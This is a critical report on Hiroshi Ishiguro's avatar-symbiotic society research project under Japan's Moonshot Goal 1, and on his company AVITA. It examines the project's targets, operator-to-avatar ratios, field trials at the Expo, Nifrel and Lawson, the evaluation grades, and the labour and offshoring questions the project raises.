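# Hiroshi Ishiguro's avatar-symbiotic society project and the company AVITA

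## Japan's Moonshot Goal 1 and Ishiguro's part in it

Hiroshi Ishiguro is a roboticist at the University of Osaka, known for building an android copy of himself. Since December 2020 he has managed a research project under Goal 1 of the Moonshot Research and Development Program, through which the Japanese government funds long-range research. The project aims for what Ishiguro calls an "avatar-symbiotic" society, in which people routinely work, study, see a doctor and meet friends through avatars. An avatar here is a robot or on-screen character that a person, called the operator, controls to act somewhere else. Ishiguro also founded AVITA, a company that sells avatar services.

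### The robots that came first

Ishiguro first used avatars to collect data. In the late 1990s he was building autonomous robots meant to interact with people, and to design one he needed to know how people behave around a robot. He could learn this with a remote-controlled robot, because its human operator could hold the conversations that no program could yet manage. *Cybernetic Avatar* (Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana, 2025), the project's own open-access book, describes how he came to see the remote-controlled robot as useful in itself. He has worked on both kinds of robot ever since.

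Ishiguro and Mohan Trivedi presented the first avatar at a robotics conference in 1999. It was a videoconferencing system on a mobile platform, which Ishiguro describes as very simple. Geminoid HI-1, an android made to look exactly like him, followed in 2006. The operator of a Geminoid sees and hears through cameras and microphones in the robot's eyes and ears and around the room. As the operator talks, software derives the robot's lip movements, head movements and facial expression, so the operator need not think about posture. In the sixth version, HI-6, the software also matches gestures to words. A greeting produces something like a bow, and "wish" or "want" makes the arms close as if to protect something.

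Ishiguro and colleagues report that children and old people tend to prefer avatars that look less human. Ishiguro also built Telenoid, a simplified figure with no evident age or sex. In 2015 he developed ERICA, an autonomous talking android, with Tatsuya Kawahara of Kyoto University, who now works on spoken dialogue in the avatar project.

Around 2010 several start-ups were selling robot avatars, and companies and hospitals bought them with high hopes. The customers gradually stopped using them, and by 2020 most of the makers had given up. Ishiguro argues that society did not yet accept remote work, and that people unwilling to work every day over an ordinary video link would not do so through a robot. He expects avatars to do better now that the pandemic has removed that obstacle. His explanation is plausible, but it also favors his case for trying again. The book's opening chapter gives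 no sales or usage figures to support it, and the next chapter calls the rarity of remote work only "one of the reasons", so price, poor connections or lack of need may also have contributed.

### How the Moonshot program works

The Moonshot program grew out of ImPACT, a five-year trial scheme that Japan set up in fiscal 2013 to back research with a high risk of failure. In the new program's founding document, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の基本的考え方について* (2018), CSTI and the Headquarters for Healthcare Policy reported complaints that some ImPACT projects lacked boldness and that the scheme attracted too few researchers from abroad. Under the Moonshot program, the government sets an ambitious goal, usually for 2050, and then recruits people to pursue it.

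The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a government body, sets most of the goals, and the healthcare headquarters sets the one on medicine. A funding agency runs each goal. For Goal 1 this is the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which issues calls for applications, signs research contracts and organises outside evaluations in the third and fifth years. A programme director oversees all the work under a goal and decides how the projects should fit together, while each project manager leads one project. Above them, a strategy council of academics, business people and ministry officials advises on the mix of projects and how to divide the money.

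Funding lasts at most ten years. According to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について（目標１・２・３・６）* (2026), CSTI reviews progress in the fifth year and decides whether a goal continues or ends. Funding for a project that began in 2020 therefore runs out around 2030, two decades before the date in the goal, so the program has to produce its own results by the date of its 2030 targets.

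The programme director for Goal 1 is Norihiro Hagita of Osaka University of Arts. He previously headed the robotics laboratory at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto where Ishiguro also directs a laboratory.

Goal 1 aims for a society in which people are free from limitations of body, brain, space and time by 2050. It is largely a response to Japan's demography. Hagita (2022), in *目標１における研究開発の進め方等について*, a presentation to the strategy council, listed the problems as a low birth rate and an ageing population, a shrinking workforce, lives that may last a hundred years, and the government's wish for every citizen to play an active part. Avatars are supposed to let each worker get more done and to bring into work people whom a fixed workplace shuts out, such as parents of small children, people caring for relatives, the very old and people with severe disabilities. The plan predates the boom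 in remote work. Hagita's slide with the targets refers to a paper for a meeting of CSTI's expert members on 30 January 2020, and JST's *Moonshot Research and Development Fiscal Year 2020 Project Manager Call for Application* (2020) opened three weeks later.

The cost of Ishiguro's project is harder to establish. JST's database entry *誰もが自在に活躍できるアバター共生社会の実現* lists a grant number and a period, fiscal 2020 to 2025, but no amount. The nearest published figure is for other projects, those recruited in the second round in 2022, for which Hagita gave a rough ceiling of 2 to 3 billion yen, including overheads, over four fiscal years. Ishiguro's project started earlier and ran longer, so its cost cannot be reliably estimated from that figure.

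### Cybernetic avatars and who works on them

The program uses the term "cybernetic avatar", or CA, which covers more than the ordinary word "avatar" suggests. The official definition, which Hagita gives in a footnote, includes robots and 3D images that stand in for a person, as well as information and robot technology that extends a person's physical, cognitive or perceptual abilities. Ishiguro defines it more narrowly, as an avatar fused with artificial intelligence. A sensor that a patient swallows counts as a cybernetic avatar under the official definition, but it is hard to see why it should under Ishiguro's.

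Seven project managers share Goal 1, and Hagita (2026), in *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」戦略推進会議*, sorts their avatars into three types.

Socio-CAs are the robots and on-screen characters that talk to people, serve customers or do physical work among them. Ishiguro shares this field with Kouta Minamizawa, whose project focuses on people with severe disabilities and on ways for several people to pool their skills in one avatar. Minamizawa's project includes the much-praised Tokyo café where disabled operators wait on tables through robots.

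BMI-CAs take their commands from the brain through a brain-machine interface, a device that reads neural signals. Ryota Kanai leads this work, and his group has threaded thin electrodes into the veins on the surface of pigs' brains, which avoids opening the skull, and still recorded good signals 49 days later. In one joint system with Ishiguro, a person with the paralysing disease ALS enters a simple sentence by thought alone, and Ishiguro's dialogue technology turns it into natural conversation.

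In-body CAs work inside the patient. Fumihito Arai's group develops swallowable sensors that measure temperature and acidity, and Yoko Yamanishi's group engineers immune cells. In laboratory cultures, one kind of cell found cancer cells that the researchers had marked, and a second kind then destroyed them.

The remaining two managers work on what all the avatars need. Fumio Shimpo works on security, law and ways to verify who is operating an avatar, and Takeshi Matsumura works on wireless networks that can connect many operators and avatars at once. Ishiguro, Minamizawa and Kanai joined in December 2020, and the other four joined in December 2022. As one of seven managers, Ishiguro is only partly responsible for the results of Goal 1 as a whole.

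### The original targets

The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* divides the four original targets into two on infrastructure and two on what it calls "cybernetic avatar life". All four commit the program to developing technology, and the two on avatar life also call for a new lifestyle that society will welcome.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | One person can operate more than ten avatars on one task, with the speed and accuracy of a single avatar | Several people can carry out large, complex tasks by remotely operating many robots and avatars in combination |
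| Avatar life | Anyone who wishes can strengthen physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for specific tasks; the program proposes a new lifestyle | Anyone who wishes can raise those abilities to the top level; the new lifestyle has spread |

The target of ten avatars by 2030 is the easiest of the four to check because it is the only one with a number. The target is ten or more in the Japanese text and "more than 10" in the official English. The ten together must be as fast and accurate as one robot with the operator's full attention, so merely switching them on and monitoring them would not be enough. No one can hold ten conversations at once, so the avatars must handle most of the work themselves and call on the operator only when they need help.

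In his slides *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone can Perform Active Roles*, Ishiguro imagines a future schoolteacher whose avatars conduct about 80 per cent of conversations on their own. If conversations are roughly equal in length, one teacher could keep up with five busy avatars. For one teacher to keep up with ten, the avatars would have to handle at least 90 per cent of conversations alone, and somewhat more in practice, since two pupils will sometimes need the teacher at the same moment.

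### The project's own milestones

Ishiguro's project has separate milestones, none of which contains a number. The 2025 milestone in JST's *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone Can Perform Active Roles* is for homemakers, elderly people and disabled people to take part in friendly conversation and other activities through avatars, in an open place such as a public facility or the World Expo in Osaka. The avatars are to coordinate with one another and recognise that users' needs differ with age, gender, nationality and disability.

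There are two milestones for 2030. In a disaster or an epidemic, specialists should be able to deploy avatars side by side in places that are hard to reach and quickly piece together what is happening there. In ordinary times, professionals in law, medicine, nursing and education should watch over elderly and disabled people through partly automated avatars, offering care, advice, or help with movement or learning at any hour. These milestones leave much to the judgement of whoever decides that the project has met them. A demonstration at the Expo could satisfy the first without showing how many avatars one operator can run, or how well.

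The project has eight research items. The first four aim to give avatars a humanlike or lifelike presence, spoken dialogue, human-level knowledge and concepts, and the ability to cooperate under shared control. The fifth covers the platform that connects avatars with operators, the sixth covers the effects of avatars on the bodies and brains of the people who use them, the seventh covers field experiments, and the eighth covers ethics. JST lists 34 researchers across these items, from a dozen or more Japanese universities and institutes, the Sony Group and a technical university in Barcelona. It lists Ishiguro under the first item only.

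### From 2020 to the second five years

Osaka University's notice *ムーンショット研究採択* (2020) announced that the project would start on 1 December 2020. In its fifth-year decision, on 28 November 2025, CSTI continued Goal 1 and three other goals that had begun at the same time. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第８０回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事概要* (2025), record a 25-minute meeting chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The council's expert members had carried out the substantive examination earlier, in hearings.

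The program continued with new targets for 2030 and new conditions. It had to choose benchmarks for comparing its work with work abroad, set specific technical levels for its eighth and tenth years, and explain how its results would reach the market. Hagita presented Goal 1's response to these conditions to the strategy council in March 2026, and the council approved it.

The new plan gives Ishiguro a larger role. Each target area now has a lead manager, with other managers working across project boundaries. Ishiguro leads two of the four areas: the shared avatar platform, to which all seven managers contribute, and Socio-CAs, where he works with Minamizawa. Kanai leads the area on brain-controlled avatars and Arai the one on in-body avatars, and Ishiguro is a partner in both. Lead managers will get priority in funding, according to Hagita's 2026 report, which sets aside about 35 per cent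 of the total for work that crosses projects.

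## Ishiguro's case for working through avatars

Ishiguro makes four separate arguments for a society in which people work through avatars. He argues that avatars would open work to people whom ordinary workplaces exclude, let a person earn a living under a second identity, and allow a shrinking population to do more work. He also argues that Japan is the place to begin. He presented the plan to other roboticists in *The realisation of an avatar-symbiotic society where everyone can perform active roles* (2021), and he develops it in the opening chapter of the book by Ishiguro and colleagues.

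### Work without the commute

Ishiguro told an audience in Barcelona that avatars remove the need, in most jobs, to be in a certain place at certain hours, according to "la Caixa" Foundation's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2025). He told Arab News Japan that disabled people could use them to work without having to think about commuting. In his slides for JST, a 70-year-old man in a Japanese village guards buildings in Brazil through an avatar. The time difference lets him cover the night shift there during his afternoon.

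Ishiguro also argues that much discrimination stems from the body, whether over skin colour, disability or gender, and that people can escape it by working through avatars. This is harder to accept than his point about access, since a remotely operated robot or screen does let someone who cannot leave home serve customers in a shop. A customer who treats an assistant worse for his skin colour is still prejudiced when the assistant appears as a cartoon character, and the assistant has had to hide his skin colour to be treated decently. Avatars are easy to defend on the more modest grounds Ishiguro gives in Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026), where he points out that many depressed people who cannot go out are very active online, and that technology gives people more options.

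His interviewer there objected that tools can also cut people off from things, because each new tool changes what they notice. Ishiguro replied, "That is evolution." He also described genes and technology as the two means by which humans evolve in a conversation that MoN Takanawa (2026) published. His reply does not really answer the objection, since evolution involves losses too, and he leaves open what people lose by working through an avatar.

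### A second identity with a real income

Ishiguro wants a "virtualized real world", in which people act through avatars in real places. People earn their income in the real world, but mistakes there are hard to recover from because failures "always haunt our one and only flesh-and-blood body". Online, they can act anonymously and, if something goes wrong, move to another virtual world or carry on under another name, but very few make a living there. A person who worked through avatars could earn real money while acting as someone else.

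The two advantages may not hold when combined. A person can walk away from a failure in a virtual world partly because few people there were depending on them, whereas paid work involves employers and customers who have good reason to remember it. Ishiguro accepts part of this. He writes that avatars remain within a single real society and must inherit some of its rules, and he wants an authentication system so that people can check, for example, that an avatar doctor is a doctor. Whoever runs that system will presumably know who is behind each avatar, so the person operating an avatar would get a fresh start with the public but keep a record with the authenticator. That may be enough for a shop assistant who had an embarrassing first week, but a doctor who has lost a licence should not get a fresh start even with the public.

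### Getting more work from fewer people

The first problem that ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* mentions is the labour shortage, which avatars could ease by bringing in more workers and letting each one do more. Ishiguro and colleagues imagine a government minister whose android performs official duties in several places, and a small city hospital that can offer the services of a general hospital because specialists visit by avatar. In Barcelona, Ishiguro complained that a teacher has to deliver the same content to every pupil at the same pace. Private tutors for everyone are impossible, but he thinks avatars could adapt lessons to each child.

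A specialist who visits patients by avatar does not have to travel but still sees one patient at a time. One person can do the work of several only if the avatars do much of it without the operator.

### Jizai in the classroom

Ishiguro calls this arrangement *jizai*, Japanese for "free". A jizai avatar acts by itself, but in line with what its operator wants, whereas a fully autonomous robot makes its own decisions. In his example, an avatar teaches routine material in a lesson at home. When a pupil asks something unexpected, the teacher takes control, answers, and hands control back. Meanwhile, the teacher's other avatars continue their own lessons.

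If an avatar's explanation of fractions does not help a pupil, the software must first detect that the lesson has gone wrong. Ishiguro and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a conversation can fail. The pupil may not be paying attention, or the avatar may mishear the words, miss their meaning, or understand a request that it cannot meet. In their book, which has a preface dated February 2024, they judge automatic detection of such failures to be far below a practical level. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a better model solves only part of the problem. In a trial at Nifrel, an aquarium and zoo in Osaka, the researchers found that few failures came from errors in language or speech recognition. More often the system had misread the situation, for instance because a visitor spoke too quietly or the camera missed a face.

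Next the software has to find a teacher. Ishiguro's slides list "operator assignment" as part of the avatar infrastructure, and if several pupils need help at once, the software must also rank them. The other avatars have to keep talking while they wait. A filler such as "well" is enough for a wait of under five seconds. For up to about ten seconds, the avatar can go back over what the pupil has said, and after that it needs a new topic. This advice draws on a study of clerks who waited for flight information while a customer was on the phone. The clerks talked for about half of the delay, often repeating the customer's own words, and only 6.3 per cent of their utterances were plain requests to wait.

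The teacher then needs to know what has happened so far. The researchers provide a summary written as a few short exchanges, which shows who said what to whom. Operators at Nifrel rated these summaries as unhelpful less often than the raw speech transcripts. When the teacher speaks, software converts the voice into the avatar's, so the pupil hears the same voice throughout.

After the teacher leaves, the avatar must continue as she would wish. Ishiguro and colleagues describe five stages in how much the software fills in for the operator:

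1. The operator supplies voice and facial expression, and the avatar adds movements.
2. The operator supplies only the voice, from which the avatar also works out the emotion.
3. The operator gives the main points, and the avatar turns them into speech.
4. The operator gives instructions, and the avatar decides what to say.
5. The avatar watches the operator's behaviour, infers what the operator wants, and acts on that.

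They concede that at the fifth stage the intention is largely the avatar's own. This is a difficulty for jizai, because a teacher with many avatars has little time to instruct each one. The more avatars she runs, the more acting "in line with her intentions" depends on what the software infers those intentions to be.

Coordinating several robots on physical work is also difficult because some tasks must wait for others. In one method from the book, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into tasks and works out their order, and a second program assigns them to robots. If the operator asks for a red block on a yellow block on a blue one, no robot may place the red block until the yellow one is in position. In simulations, this method completed more tasks and broke fewer constraints than two other methods, though it was less efficient.

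### What a few seconds of human help can do

Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, tested the handover between software and operator. Sixty students each talked for eight minutes, on a topic of their choice, to an on-screen character that listened and responded. A human operator spoke through the character for 20 students, software ran it alone for another 20, and software ran it with an operator who could step in for the remaining 20.

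In pilot sessions the researchers had let operators decide when to intervene. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the result no better than the software alone. For the main experiment the researchers therefore had the software prompt the operator, who could take over only when it did so. A prompt appeared when:

- the user was silent for more than four seconds;
- the user gave two very short answers in a row;
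- the character gave three stock replies in a row;
- the character's last four replies contained no follow-up question or emotional response.

The human operator scored best on all five measures. The mixed system averaged higher than the software alone on every measure, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest in the conversation, not for naturalness, timing or user satisfaction. The median session had 4.5 takeovers, and the operator spoke for an average of 18.5 seconds, about 4 per cent of the session. Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that it had improved the conversation.

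So a few seconds of human speech may be enough to make people feel better listened to. But the researchers had told students in the mixed group that a person would be listening in, and knowing this could have raised their scores for empathy and interest. The operator also knew the purpose of the experiment. Each operator handled only one conversation, so we can learn little from the experiment about how many avatars one person can run. In a separate test by the same group, one operator managed three conversations.

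### How many avatars one person can run

The program's original target was for one person to run ten or more. Some invented figures help to show what that would take. Suppose each avatar needs its operator for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. With *n* avatars, the chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Time each avatar needs help | Number of avatars | Chance that two or more need help at once | Average demand on the operator's time |
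|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 2% | 50 | 26% | 100% |

If ten avatars each need help 10 per cent of the time, helping them takes all of the operator's time, and pupils will often have to wait. At 2 per cent, the operator can easily manage all ten. Real requests will probably cluster more than these averages suggest, since an earthquake or a hard topic in a shared lesson would leave many avatars needing help at once.

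The calculation also leaves out the effort of switching between conversations. If ten conversations each needed help as often as the median one in the experiment by Kawai and colleagues, the operator would get a prompt about every eleven seconds and have to catch up on a different conversation each time. Their software chose its replies from templates, and a current language model should need help less often. Even so, the number of interruptions may limit an operator sooner than total speaking time does.

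The table also shows a conflict between two of Ishiguro's arguments, that avatars can ease a shortage of workers and that they can give disabled and elderly people jobs as operators. An avatar that needs help 10 per cent of the time provides six minutes of human work an hour. At 2 per cent it provides a little over one minute, and it takes fifty avatars to keep one operator busy. That helps a country short of workers, but it leaves fewer jobs for operators unless the number of avatars in use grows as fast as each avatar's need for help falls. Asked in Barcelona whether people would ever accept robot doubles, Ishiguro said that people should see his creations as tools that expand human abilities, not as substitutes for human beings. But a tool that expands one operator's abilities can still reduce the number of operators an employer needs.

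A worker can also use a second avatar without handing the conversation to software. *'I am both here and there' Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (2023) describes a café where disabled workers each controlled two robots. A worker could speak to customers through one robot while making a simple movement with the other to attract their attention. This lets the worker do more for those customers but does little to solve a labour shortage.

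### Whether Japan is the place to start

Ishiguro expects the virtualized real world to begin in Japan and then spread abroad, as Japanese game consoles did. He says Japan is good at making both humanoid robots and animated characters, and that its people accept them easily. He cites the popularity of VTubers, who stream video while appearing as animated characters. He thinks people in the West find such figures harder to accept in daily life. He told Nautilus that Europeans regard humans as special and separate from nature, while the Japanese see humans as part of nature and so accept new technology without hesitation. *This professor asked his robot clone about the future* (Kageyama, 2026) reports that, at a robotics summit in Tokyo, he called Japan "the ideal place" for robots in society.

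Some evidence supports this. Kageyama cites a Pew survey in which about 28 per cent of people in Japan were anxious about AI, against 50 per cent in the United States, though someone who isn't anxious about AI may still not want to deal with a robot receptionist. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* (Kamide, Horikawa and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which Americans became less comfortable as robots became more humanlike, while Japanese participants did not.

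Their own results, from a study that Ishiguro co-wrote, are less favourable to him. They showed 120 people in Japan and 120 in Dubai a video of the android ERICA working as a remotely operated receptionist, and a video of the woman who operated it. On a nine-point scale of discomfort, the Japanese participants gave the android 4.67 and the Dubai participants gave it 4.10. The android caused significantly more discomfort than the woman only in Japan.

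The researchers then had 28 people in Dubai and 30 in Japan talk to the android in person. This time the Japanese participants reported less discomfort, 2.41 against 3.46, but they were also more comfortable with the human operator, so the result does not clearly support Ishiguro. They rated her much warmer than the android, 7.92 against 5.78, while in Dubai the gap was about half a point. The live samples were small, and the researchers recruited passers-by in Dubai but used a recruitment company in Japan. The two studies show that Japanese people are not always the most welcoming, but neither included a Western country, so they cannot settle Ishiguro's comparison.

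*Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025), which Ishiguro also co-authored, reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents from six groups of countries. Overall, 67.3 per cent accepted robot avatars in customer service, ranging from 63.4 per cent of Westerners to 74.1 per cent of Emiratis. No group differed significantly from the whole sample. The result gives no sign of a general Western reluctance, although Westerners who have chosen to live in Dubai may be unusually open to new technology.

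The groups did disagree about appearance. The "Other Asia" group, which included people from Japan, China and the Philippines, liked cartoonish robots more than the sample as a whole did, and Westerners liked them less. This fits what Ishiguro says about animated characters. But only 33.3 per cent of the Asian group accepted highly realistic androids, the kind for which Ishiguro is famous, compared with 69.4 per cent of Emiratis. The survey used pictures of ERICA to represent these androids.

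An avatar's workplace seems to matter more than the customer's country of origin. In the Dubai survey by Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 74.5 per cent accepted robot avatars in shopping malls, but only 39.4 per cent did in schools and 37.4 per cent in hospitals and clinics, which are two of the main settings in Ishiguro's vision. Respondents judged still pictures and imagined situations, and they might change their minds after meeting a useful robot.

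## What the field trials and AVITA's business have shown

Ishiguro's project has tested its avatars with the public in shops, clinics, nurseries and an aquarium, and at a World Expo. In its fifth-year review of the Goal 1 projects, *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）*, the funding agency JST counted 94 trials of public acceptance and gave Ishiguro's project its top grade.

### How many avatars ran at once

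JST credits the project with a platform that has run a cumulative 1,000 avatars on different tasks and in different places. A cumulative count can include the same avatar several times. CSTI's draft fifth-year assessment states more precisely that the platform can connect more than 100 avatars at once, and 1,000 in simulation. A 2023 trial called Avatar Matsuri, or "avatar festival", supports the smaller figure, since JST records that the project deployed over 100 avatars in it.

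CSTI also mentions a demonstration in which one person operated 20 avatars on a simple task. That is twice the number in the original 2030 target, but the target also covered speed and accuracy, and CSTI gives no figures for either.

The new target drops the requirement on speed and accuracy. By 2030, several people should together operate ten or more avatars or robots on several tasks, using a platform safe and reliable enough for general use. Two operators already coordinated more than ten avatars on simple household and hospital tasks in 2024, according to Osaka University's annual report on Ishiguro's project. The target number is therefore easy to reach, and the hard part will be making the platform safe and reliable enough.

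### Trials in Osaka and Dubai

The largest trial of 2024, Avatar Land, ran for 20 days in September at a newly opened commercial complex in Osaka and another complex in Tokyo. The researchers installed 23 fixed robots, 8 mobile ones and 16 on-screen characters, which gave directions, greeted customers and patrolled. Operators worked from five places, including a school in Tokyo and a hospital in Nagasaki. More than 5,200 members of the public took part, and the researchers collected 2,285 questionnaires. One operator, with help from a language model, covered avatars at 15 spots around the Osaka complex.

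In another test at the Osaka site, two non-specialist operators from a temp agency looked after four fixed robots and two mobile ones while the researchers caused problems on purpose. The operators dealt with the problems, and every visitor got the full planned conversation.

At Nifrel, a mobile robot spent 28 days in late 2024 telling visitors about the animals. A language model generated its speech using facts about the animals and what the visitor was looking at, and a human operator could step in. Visitors rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven in 50 of 65 conversations. The operator supplied less than 30 per cent of the robot's utterances, and the researchers conclude that the system cut the cost of control by over 70 per cent. This overstates the saving, because an operator who must be ready to speak is working even while the robot talks.

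One operator also ran six fixed robots at the Nifrel aquarium, and the researchers put the cost at a sixth of the usual. This assumes that each robot would otherwise have needed its own operator, but without robots the aquarium might not have posted six guides.

The sales trial took place in February 2025 in a Dubai branch of Daiso, a Japanese discount chain. The researchers installed ten avatars, and one operator ran several of them at once to help customers find their way around. JST states that the project confirmed a sales effect in Dubai, but does not say how large it was or what the researchers compared sales with. In its report, Osaka University concludes only that one operator could provide the service. Without sales figures from comparable days or shops, there is no way to tell a lasting effect from curiosity about the robots.

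A smaller trial comes closer to Ishiguro's picture of specialists who visit by avatar. Two psychiatrists use an avatar for an hour each week to advise the doctor and nurses at a clinic on a remote island in Nagasaki prefecture. This clearly helps the island, but an ordinary video call might work as well, and the report does not compare the two.

### Six months at the Expo

Ishiguro produced "Future of Life", one of the signature pavilions at Expo 2025 in Osaka, which gave the project its own venue. Its avatars guided visitors there on all 184 days of the Expo, from 13 April to 13 October. ATR's *The "Avatar Symbiotic Society" project, Social Field Experiment" at the EXPO 2025* (2025) puts attendance at over 600,000 and says 11,065 people watched tours of the pavilion from a robot's viewpoint. JST counts more than 18,000 performances, or about 98 a day. ATR's pictures show set-ups with one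 operator running either two or seven avatars.

A six-month run is much better evidence of durability than a trial of three or four weeks. ATR's *多様なサービスを支えるCA基盤の開発* concludes that the platform was stable and useful, but doesn't give breakdown rates or operators' working hours. ATR also surveyed visitors on whether they would accept avatars in society. People who choose to visit a pavilion about robots are probably more welcoming than the average shopper, so even a very favourable result might not reflect wider acceptance.

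To help meet the project's 2025 milestone, the researchers had signed up about 150 older volunteers as operators by the end of March 2025, exceeding the target of 100, and built them a control system with physical buttons. Hagita reports that Goal 1 met all its milestones for 2025.

### What the top grade means

JST gives its top grade, S, to projects that have carried out a sound plan and achieved more than expected. Kanai, Arai and Yamanishi also received an S, while Minamizawa, Shimpo and Matsumura received an A. JST grades each project against its own plan, and Ishiguro's published milestones contain no numbers. The grade does not show that avatars save labour or that customers will pay for them.

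Under JST's rules, the programme director grades the projects with the help of advisers. Hagita was therefore grading projects he oversees, and poor grades would have reflected badly on him too. One of the twelve advisers heads the institute that employs Matsumura. The reviewers still told Matsumura that his design for the next five years was unfinished, and told Shimpo that his group's face recognition fell short of international standards.

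The reviewers met on 29 and 30 August 2025, when the Expo had been open for 140 days. But according to the published assessment, the pavilion hosted more than 180 days of performances, so JST either finished the text after the Expo closed or counted days still to come.

A separate panel, which included robotics researchers from Italy and Singapore, judged the programme as a whole. According to Hagita, it found results far above expectations. But it also asked the programme to show more clearly how avatars would raise society's productivity. This is a serious gap after five years of trials, since higher productivity is one of the two main promised benefits of Goal 1.

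### AVITA and its clients

Ishiguro founded AVITA in June 2021, six months after the project began, and is its president and chief executive. His deputy, Shogo Nishiguchi, had started a VTuber business at the broadcaster Nippon TV in 2018. In a presentation to a committee of Japan's economy ministry, AVITA (2026) reported that it had raised 1.89 billion yen from corporate investors. It had 140 staff, including agency workers and contractors, and branches in Dubai and South Korea.

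AVITA's customer-service product, AVACOM, shows an animated character on a monitor, tablet or website. AI answers first and can draw on the client's documents. When a question needs human judgement or tact, a remote operator takes over, and one operator can cover several sites. The company also sells Avatore, which uses AI to train staff in conversation without a human trainer.

The clients AVITA lists include the Keio railway, which serves passengers at several stations from one base, and Naha Airport, which uses avatars to answer questions in several languages. At a nursery in a JR East station, an avatar reads picture books to children. Kindai University has avatars in its library and has tried one at its hospital's reception desk.

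The presentation includes no figures for revenue, how many operators work through AVACOM, what they earn or how long their shifts are. The client list shows that organisations are willing to try avatars, but not whether they keep using them. Makers of robot avatars found in the 2010s that trials did not always lead to continued use.

### Lawson's remote shop assistants

AVITA's best-documented client is the convenience-store chain Lawson, which began using its avatars in 2022, mainly to help customers with self-checkouts. Asia Business Daily's *Working Part-Time at a Japanese Convenience Store in Sweden* reports that about 70 operators were serving 28 stores at the end of November 2024. Operators can work from home, and tech360.tv reports that Lawson supplies their equipment.

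Lawson estimated that the avatars saved shop staff an average of more than an hour and a half of till work per store. If that means per day, the 28 stores saved about 42 hours a day, or 36 minutes for each operator. If operators worked more than 36 minutes a day on average, they spent more time working than they saved at the tills. They also greeted customers and recommended products, which may be worth paying for, but these figures do not show that Lawson needed less labour overall.

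In 2023 a Lawson manager announced a plan for 1,000 avatar workers by 2025. AVITA's February 2026 presentation gives no updated count and describes the Lawson deployment only as "multiple stores".

### From screens to humanoids

AVITA has since moved into physical robots. On 2 March 2026 it began a partnership with the telecoms company KDDI to build humanoids in Japan for customer service. KDDI (2026) said AVITA would contribute its avatar technology and KDDI its network and its experience using data to train humanoids. The companies also want to make the robots better at moving autonomously.

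The humanoid is called Hinata, which means "place in the sun". TelecomTV's *MWC26* (2026) reported that KDDI had scheduled commercial trials for the autumn at planned sites including care facilities, art museums and its own phone shops. The partners then added Google's Gemini model and demonstrated the robot in Tokyo on 30 and 31 July, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI and Avita integrate Gemini AI model into jointly developed humanoid* (2026). AVITA has a similar agreement in South Korea, and Digital Today's *MegazoneCloud, Japan's AVITA to co-develop physical AI business models* describes plans for services built on autonomous robots. These announcements describe what the robots will do but include little about the people who might operate them.

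### Who has gained work

The best evidence that avatars can bring excluded people into work comes from the Avatar Robot Café DAWN in Tokyo, which is part of Minamizawa's project rather than Ishiguro's. The operators there use small robots called OriHime. Kentaro Yoshifuji, who runs Ory Laboratory, developed OriHime after experiencing severe social withdrawal himself, according to *Cybernetic Avatar Technology and Social System Design*, from Keio University's graduate school of media design (KMD), where Minamizawa teaches.

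The café and its travelling versions have had a cumulative 180 disabled operators and more than 160,000 visitors, according to JST's review. Pupils from special-needs schools have also tried the work there, according to JST's 2024 report on Minamizawa's project. Minamizawa received an A, a lower grade than Ishiguro's, partly because some of his other work had not yet reached large-scale trials.

AVACOM is meant to save work by having the AI answer easy questions while the operator handles the rest. DAWN instead creates work for operators, because customers come largely to talk with them. In one experiment at the café, two operators shared the arms of a single robot to decorate a cake. DAWN has a loyal following, but most shops could not attract customers by offering conversation with operators, so it is hard to know how many such jobs there could be.

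In Ishiguro's own trials, many of the operators from excluded groups were volunteers or patients. Some older volunteers received points to spend in local shops. They liked the points, but several struggled with the smartphone app. In a separate test, on-screen advice from software made 13 older operators 1.7 times as fast, on average, at tasks such as looking up products.

Psychiatric patients remotely served visitors to Avatar Land. In another study, 40 participants practised speaking to strangers through an avatar on five consecutive days, and the researchers report better self-esteem and motivation in 32 of them. They mention no comparison group, so the attention and practice may explain part of the gain. The results are encouraging as therapy and a way to meet people, but they do not show that anyone got a job.

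Lawson pays its operators, and its manager said the work suits people of any age and those whose disabilities prevent them from commuting. The press reports do not break down the 70 operators by age or disability. Even if all of them had previously been excluded from work, Lawson and DAWN together would account for about 250 people, while AVITA expects Japan to be short of about 35 million workers by 2050.

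### Pay, offshoring and monitoring

Lawson hired its first overseas operator, a Japanese national in Sweden, to serve customers during Japan's early morning. In *Short on workers, Japan retailer hires remote cashiers living overseas*, Ryall quotes Roy Larke, a specialist in Japanese retail at the University of Waikato, who says that convenience stores "rely heavily on a good supply of cheap labour". Larke expected chains to adopt remote-operator systems because part-time wages had reached a record in November 2024.

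AVITA argues that operators who cover several sites can earn more. They may well produce more per hour, but employers have to share that gain only if operators are hard to replace. Remote work makes them easier to replace because people can apply from anywhere.

Lawson is looking abroad for workers because the time difference spares someone in Japan a night shift. For now it is not seeking the cheapest workers. It has hired a Japanese speaker, and its other planned locations include New York as well as Brazil. But the need to speak Japanese may not protect operators in Japan for long. Osaka University describes a test in which an operator in Japan ran a reception robot in Spain while a language model translated. Hagita plans to count foreign operators as one measure of the programme's success. Using them makes sense for a country short of workers, but a disabled operator in Japan would face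 more competition for the same shifts.

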